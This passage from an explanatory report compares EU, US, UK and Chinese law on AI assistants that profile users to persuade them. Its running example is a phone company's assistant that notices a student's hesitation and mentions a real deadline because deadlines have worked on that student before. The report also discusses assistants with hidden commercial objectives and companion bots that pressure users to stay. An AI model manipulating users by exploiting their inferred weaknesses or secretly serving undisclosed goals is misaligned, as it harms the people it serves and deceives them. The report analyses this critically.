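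Article 10 would ban all traders, not just platforms, from running online interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate" consumers, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. That would close the gap in the DSA. It is less certain whether an assistant's choice of one sentence over another counts as running an interface.

The proposal also blacklists ten deceptive designs. According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, the list in a draft leaked beforehand included false claims about a product's availability or popularity, repeated scarcity warnings during payment, and constant pressure to change a choice already made. That list does not include a true statement that the €45 contract is the most popular, or a single mention of a real deadline.

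Personalised advertising would remain legal for adults unless it uses sensitive data. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that a Commission official called it a lawful business model. The Commission's own impact assessment had preferred an option that also banned personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities in general. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12, on advertising, does not contain this ban, which would have covered the student most directly. Academics also proposed, through the DSA Observatory (2026), treating the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of the care that every trader owes its customers.

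Much may therefore depend on who counts as vulnerable. The proposal mentions age, disability, credulity and any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to pressure. A tired student at midnight fits her description, but the tiredness would probably not be grave enough to meet the proposal's test.

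Another article covers assistants that can sign contracts for their users. Users would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some or none. But if the assistant's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, it would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation whatever the user had chosen, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). An independent assistant that earned a commission on the €45 contract would have to tell the student about the commission. This would make assistants more open, although the labels in the sponsored-book experiment suggest that it might have little effect on choices. The article does not seem to cover an assistant that recommends a contract but cannot conclude one.

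The proposal also treats the decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision, which matters for companion apps that pressure users to stay. Companies would have to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models.

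The proposed rules are not yet binding. Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, so they are unlikely to help a student before 2028. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

### Enforcement so far

European authorities have acted against AI assistants, but for reasons other than behavioural profiling. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly over transparency, age checks and the legal ground for training ChatGPT, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. In 2025 the same authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million for similar reasons. As of December 2026, no authority appears to have published a decision against an assistant for estimating how its users decide, or to have announced a fine under the AI Act's two bans on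 manipulation and exploitation.

### Where each step of the phone case stands

European Union law is clearest about the use of personal data and about false statements, and least clear about whether a company may use its knowledge of a person's weakness to choose which true statements to show them.

| Step | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the student's messages and when they arrive | Clearly covered | The GDPR requires a legal ground and a stated purpose |
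| Reading deleted text or mouse movements from the device | Clearly covered | The ePrivacy Directive normally requires consent |
| Storing the estimate "gives in to deadlines" | Clearly covered | It is profiling, and the student can ask to see it and object to its use in marketing |
| Learning to mention deadlines without storing an estimate | Arguable | The definition of profiling may fit, but the student has nothing to inspect |
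| Inventing a midnight deadline | Clearly covered | Consumer law bans it in all circumstances |
| Writing "nothing to pay today" and leaving the two-year total to the student | Arguable | The monthly price and the term may be all the company has to state |
| Mentioning a real deadline because this student gives in to them | Arguable | It may be undue influence, but the loss is probably too small for the AI Act |
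| Not telling the student, at that moment, that a profile chose the message | Largely uncovered | A general privacy notice is usually enough |

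## What rules apply in the United States, the United Kingdom and China?

The United States, the United Kingdom and China also have laws that apply to persuasion profiles. Some apply as soon as a company collects data, while others apply only once it draws an inference, makes an important decision, causes harm or hides something.

Suppose the phone company sells its contracts in all three countries. When the student doesn't reply for ten minutes, the assistant infers that the student is hesitating and writes "this offer ends at midnight", because deadlines have persuaded this student before. The deadline is real, and every customer pays the same price.

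### Deception and unfairness in US federal law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The main federal rule that applies to profiling users to persuade them is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every industry.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their choice. Under a 1983 policy statement, when a seller aims a message at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone. An invented deadline would clearly be deceptive, but the phone company's deadline is real, so the FTC would have to argue that the company misled the student by leaving out why the assistant mentioned it.

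Unfairness fits the case better. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so a loss of €120 for each of 100,000 students might be enough. It is unsettled whether the same losses would be counted together under the EU's AI Act.

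It is harder to decide whether the student could have avoided the loss. The company would argue that anyone can multiply €45 by 24, or wait a day and accept that the offer may be gone. The FTC could cite its 1980 statement, which is aimed at a seller who "takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". A known weakness for deadlines looks like such an obstacle, but the FTC does not appear to have applied this argument to a persuasion profile.

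The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) largest case about steering customers concerned screen design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle charges that it had signed people up for Prime without clear consent and made cancelling difficult. The sum included a $1 billion penalty, which the FTC could seek because a separate law on online subscriptions also applied. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, made it harder for the agency to win refunds.

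States have similar laws, and many let consumers sue. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general used such laws to file coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. They mainly allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. This allegation is not about persuasion profiles, but the lawsuits show that states will use general consumer law against the maker of an AI assistant.

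### Hidden objectives

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the ban on deception to the answers AI systems give. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC quotes AI companies' marketing to show that they present their products as tools for getting the best available answer. A company that secretly steers answers toward another goal may therefore deceive its users.

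The proposal is mainly about ideology, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes its reasoning as covering undisclosed objectives in general, if they replace the ones users ask for or reasonably expect. An independent assistant that secretly earned a commission on the €45 contract would seem to be covered. The phone company's own assistant is a weaker case, because most people expect a seller's assistant to sell.

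According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the theory applies to companies that intentionally design a system to pursue a hidden objective. It might not cover an assistant that learned to use deadlines during sales training, though the FTC could still rely on the ordinary deception test. A company could reduce its risk by disclosing the objective outside the terms of service, prominently enough to change what users expect. In the sponsored-book experiment, most people couldn't name the favoured books even with a warning and labels, so a short notice might not be prominent enough.

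The comment period ended on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. A final statement would only explain how the agency interprets existing law and would not bind courts.

### Companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they deal with the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It also asked how the companies make money from user engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations, both of which are directly relevant to persuasion. The answers could show whether any of the companies estimates how its users decide.

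The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so they do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It had not published its report by June 2026, when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the findings would guide enforcement and signalled a cautious approach.

Some states have already passed laws on companion apps. Since November 2025, New York has required these apps to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, which has applied since January 2026, has similar requirements and also makes operators remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The California law lets people sue, as Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* noted when the bill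 passed the State Assembly.

An early version of the California bill would have banned companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them chatting, but legislators removed this ban. Neither state's law specifically forbids a companion from telling an adult who says goodbye that it has one more thing to say. California's law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it would not cover the phone company's assistant.

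A narrower law in Utah addresses persuasion profiles much more directly. Since May 2025, the maker of a mental health chatbot may not use what a user types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present the ad, except when the ad is for the chatbot itself. The ban on tailoring how an ad is presented would cover a deadline chosen because the user seemed hesitant. The law requires no proof of harm, but it applies only to chatbots that offer something like a conversation with a therapist.

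### Inferences in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) was the first US law to name inferences as personal information, according to Blanke (2022). Its definition includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a person's preferences, "psychological trends, predispositions, behavior" and attitudes (quoted in WilmerHale, *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an “Inference” under the CCPA*, 2022). A profile entry such as "hesitates over long contracts and gives in to deadlines" fits this definition better than it fits any list of sensitive data in EU law.

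A Californian student could therefore ask the phone company for the estimate. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this right covers inferences a business makes itself as well as those it buys. Crowell & Moring's *California AG Interprets Inferences Under CCPA* explains that a business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, but it can't withhold an inference just by calling it a trade secret. The student could get the estimate without learning the formula behind it.

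Seeing the estimate does not stop the company from using it. The CCPA lets people stop a business from selling their data or sharing it for ads based on their activity across different companies. A student could use this right to stop a study app from selling their profile to a lender, but it doesn't cover the phone company's use of its own records to persuade its own customer. If the assistant has only learned to mention deadlines after long silences, without building a profile of the student, there may be no inference to disclose.

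### Automated decisions and advertising

California also has rules on automated decision-making. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use it for major decisions about financial services, housing, school admissions, employment or healthcare must notify people and give them a choice, according to Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations*. Clearwater notes in *CCPA's New Era* that the rules exclude advertising from these "significant decisions".

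Earlier drafts would also have covered profiling for behavioural advertising, including ads based on what people do on a company's own website. California's privacy agency dropped this provision after the state's governor urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. In its account of the changes, the agency listed "behavioral advertising" among the definitions it had deleted because they were no longer necessary (CPPA, 2025).

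Even without that exclusion, the rules would probably not cover the midnight message. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and the assistant only influences the student's decision. The rules would cover an automated system that refused the student a loan, but probably not one that persuaded the student to take a loan.

About 20 states now have general privacy laws, and most of them let people opt out of some profiling. Virginia's law, which is typical, lets people opt out of profiling that supports decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, meaning a company's decisions to provide or deny things such as loans, housing, insurance, education, jobs or healthcare. The opt-out doesn't cover sales messages, because they don't deny anyone these things. Utah and Iowa don't offer this opt-out.

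Virginians can also opt out of targeted advertising, but the law's definition excludes ads based on activity on a company's own websites and ads that respond to a person's request for information. A conversation with the phone company's assistant about its contracts falls under both exceptions.

Virginia requires companies to assess profiling in writing if it carries a foreseeable risk of unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, or of financial injury to them. The phone company might therefore have to weigh the risks of targeting hesitant customers and show the assessment to the attorney general on request, but the student would have no right to see it.

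Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a law that gives consumers information and other rights when companies use automated systems to make important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Like the opt-outs, the law covers the decisions companies make about people, not how companies persuade them.

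### Personalised prices in New York

Since 10 November 2025, New York has required businesses that use a consumer's personal data to set a price to state next to the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". According to Data Protection Report's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Law* (2025), the law's definition of personal data covers anything that a business could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. That is broad enough to include a pause in a logged-in chat, as well as the mouse movements and abandoned carts that FTC staff found retailers can track.

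The company wouldn't have to display the notice for the midnight message alone, because the price stays the same. It would have to display it if the assistant offered €20 off because the student had hesitated. The student wouldn't learn from the notice that hesitation was the reason for the discount, or whether other customers pay more.

The state can seek up to $1,000 per violation without proving that anyone was harmed, according to Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*. A retailers' association challenged the law on free-speech grounds before it took effect, but a federal court upheld it because the required notice was "plainly factual", as The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* reports. That reasoning would make it easier for a state to defend a similar notice about personalised messages, but such a notice would be harder to design because an assistant adapts almost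 every answer to the user in some way.

### Attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried several times to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that uses lawsuits and federal regulation against state laws the administration considers harmful (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so these laws stay in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

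The order also led to the FTC's proposal on hidden objectives. In it, the FTC (2026) argues that a law such as Colorado's may push companies to distort their systems' answers, and that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that companies could then be accused of deceiving consumers for changing an AI's answers to comply with a state law.

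EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, objects that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. In its longer comment to the agency, EPIC (2026) argues that the federal government can override them only through legislation.

Two draft bills in Congress would limit state AI laws. One, by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would stop states from regulating "the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. New York's pricing notice and California's privacy law don't target how companies develop models, so they might still apply. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have worked on another draft, which would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the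 government block unsafe models. As of December 2026, neither draft appears to have become law.

### The United Kingdom: looser data rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed parts of it. The phone company still needs a legal ground to process the student's messages. The student can still ask to see the estimate of their hesitation, and can stop its use in direct marketing by objecting.

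In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the largest change to the rules on automated decisions. Most of its remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator. Until then, British law, like Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, prohibited most fully automated decisions with significant effects. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new approach as "allow-with-safeguards". Companies may make such decisions, but must inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

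Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that a stricter rule remains for significant decisions that use special category data, such as information about health. Information about a user's hesitation is not special category data.

A British company that uses an automated credit check to refuse the student a phone contract can now rely on its legitimate interests more easily than a company in the EU, provided it offers the safeguards. The change makes little difference to the midnight message, because the student makes the decision to sign and the message itself would probably not count as a significant decision under either version of the rules.

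Two other changes matter more for persuasion. The Act lists direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest, which the EU's GDPR does only in its preamble. It also gives organisations more freedom to reuse personal data for AI training and development, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026). Training an assistant on past sales chats may therefore be easier to justify in the UK than in the EU.

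The ICO's draft guidance on the new rules also covers profiling. The ICO consulted on it until 29 May 2026 (Freeths, *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, 2026).

### The United Kingdom: stronger consumer enforcement

Parliament loosened the data rules but made consumer law easier to enforce. Since 6 April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has governed unfair commercial practices. It keeps most of the bans Britain adopted from the EU's directive, including the ban on inventing a deadline to rush a customer. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which previously had to go to court, can now decide for itself that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

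When a deadline is real, the most relevant rule is again the ban on aggressive practices, which include undue influence. The ban applies only if the practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision. If a trader could foresee that a practice would affect a vulnerable group, the CMA can judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group.

The Act describes vulnerability more broadly than the EU's directive does. Besides age, health and credulity, it includes people's circumstances, so a student who is short of money or tired at midnight might qualify. It is less clear whether "people who give in to deadlines" would qualify as a group, because their vulnerability lies in how they decide rather than in their circumstances. A company that had tested its deadlines on these customers would struggle to claim that it could not foresee the effect.

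Early enforcement has dealt with simpler cases. In November 2025 the CMA opened its first investigations under the new powers, including one into whether the furniture retailer Wayfair ended its time-limited sales when it said it would. Regulators can check such a claim without knowing anything about a customer's profile.

An EU rule that began to apply after Brexit requires sellers to tell customers when a price has been personalised automatically. The UK has no equivalent, so a seller there who offered a customer a €20 discount for hesitating would have no specific duty to disclose the personalisation. Hiding it could still be a misleading omission if it affected customers' decisions.

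### China: a right to refuse personalised marketing

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, also gives people a way to refuse personalised marketing. The law defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse or evaluate things such as a person's habits, interests or finances, and then making a decision. Article 24 sets three rules for it:

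- Companies must make the process transparent and the results fair, and may not unreasonably give people different prices or other terms.
- Companies that use it for marketing must also offer an option that isn't based on personal characteristics, or a convenient way to refuse.
- People can demand an explanation of decisions that significantly affect their rights and interests, and can refuse decisions made only by automated means.

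The third rule resembles European law and probably wouldn't cover a sales message. The second applies however minor the decision is. If the assistant chooses the deadline because of the student's past behaviour, the company is using automated decision-making to market to an individual, and the student must have a way to refuse. The company could argue that a chat reply is part of a service the student requested. That argument is stronger for an answer about prices than for an unprompted message after ten minutes of silence.

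Chinese law also lacks the legitimate-interests ground that companies use in Europe and Britain. The phone company could process the student's messages to provide the service or perform the contract, but would probably need the student's consent to work out how they respond to pressure.

### China: recommendation algorithms

In China, separate rules on recommendation algorithms have applied since March 2022. They cover systems that select, rank or push information to users, and systems that generate content. Providers must tell users that they use such an algorithm and explain its basic principles, purpose and main mechanism. They must also let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and select or delete the tags that the algorithm uses to target them.

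If the phone company's assistant stored the tag "gives in to deadlines", a student in China could remove it. This is a more direct remedy than California's right to see an inference. The student couldn't remove a pattern that exists only as a tendency spread across a model's parameters, but could still ask to have personalisation switched off.

The rules forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They also forbid unreasonable price differences based on consumers' preferences or buying habits. This ban responds to complaints that shopping and travel apps charged loyal customers more. A discount for hesitant customers could break this rule, since decisive customers would pay more for the same phone, but the authorities have much room to judge what is "unreasonable".

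### China: emotional manipulation by human-like AI

China's newest rules prohibit emotional manipulation that induces users to make irrational decisions, as the World Internet Conference (2026) reports. They also ban content that makes users emotionally dependent in ways that could distort their real relationships. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other departments issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

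Unlike the EU's AI Act, the ban as reported there does not require proof of significant harm. But it raises the question of when a decision is irrational. It seems clearly irrational for a lonely user to pay for another month because an AI companion claims it would suffer without them. A student who takes a contract that costs €120 more may have a good reason, such as not having €480.

The rules are also limited in scope. When the regulator published a draft in December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that it could cover only companions or virtually all chatbots, depending on the definitions in the final text. The final version applies to services that simulate human personality and communication in "sustained emotional interactions", according to Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*. An assistant that answers questions about phone contracts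 probably doesn't qualify, but it might if the company gave it a name and a personality and had it regularly ask how the student's week had been.

### What triggers each rule?

The table shows how the five possible triggers apply to the original message, in which the assistant mentions a real deadline because the student hesitated, and the price does not change.

| Trigger | United States | United Kingdom | China |
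|---|---|---|---|
| Using personal data | Partly. State privacy laws require notice, but generally no legal ground for ordinary data | Yes. The company needs a legal ground, possibly legitimate interests | Yes. The company probably needs consent |
| Inferring a trait | In California, if the company builds a profile. The student can see the estimate | Yes. The student can see the estimate and object to its use in marketing | Yes. The student can see the estimate, and can delete it if a recommendation algorithm uses it as a tag |
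| Making an automated decision | No. The student decides to sign | No, for the same reason | Yes for marketing, which the student can refuse |
| Causing harm or applying pressure | Perhaps, if the FTC shows substantial injury that students could not avoid | Perhaps, as undue influence | Probably not, unless the assistant offers an emotional relationship |
| Failing to disclose something | Perhaps, if the assistant seems independent but secretly serves a seller | Perhaps, if the company hides something that matters to the choice | Yes, if the company doesn't explain its algorithm in general terms |

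Small changes to the message would alter these answers. If it offered a €20 discount, New York would require a notice and China's ban on unreasonable price differences could apply. An invented deadline would break consumer law in all three countries, whatever the company knew about the student.

If the company instead sent the same true deadline to every customer, the student would read the same sentence, but the rules on profiling would no longer apply to it. That could be the most profitable choice anyway if enough customers give in to deadlines.
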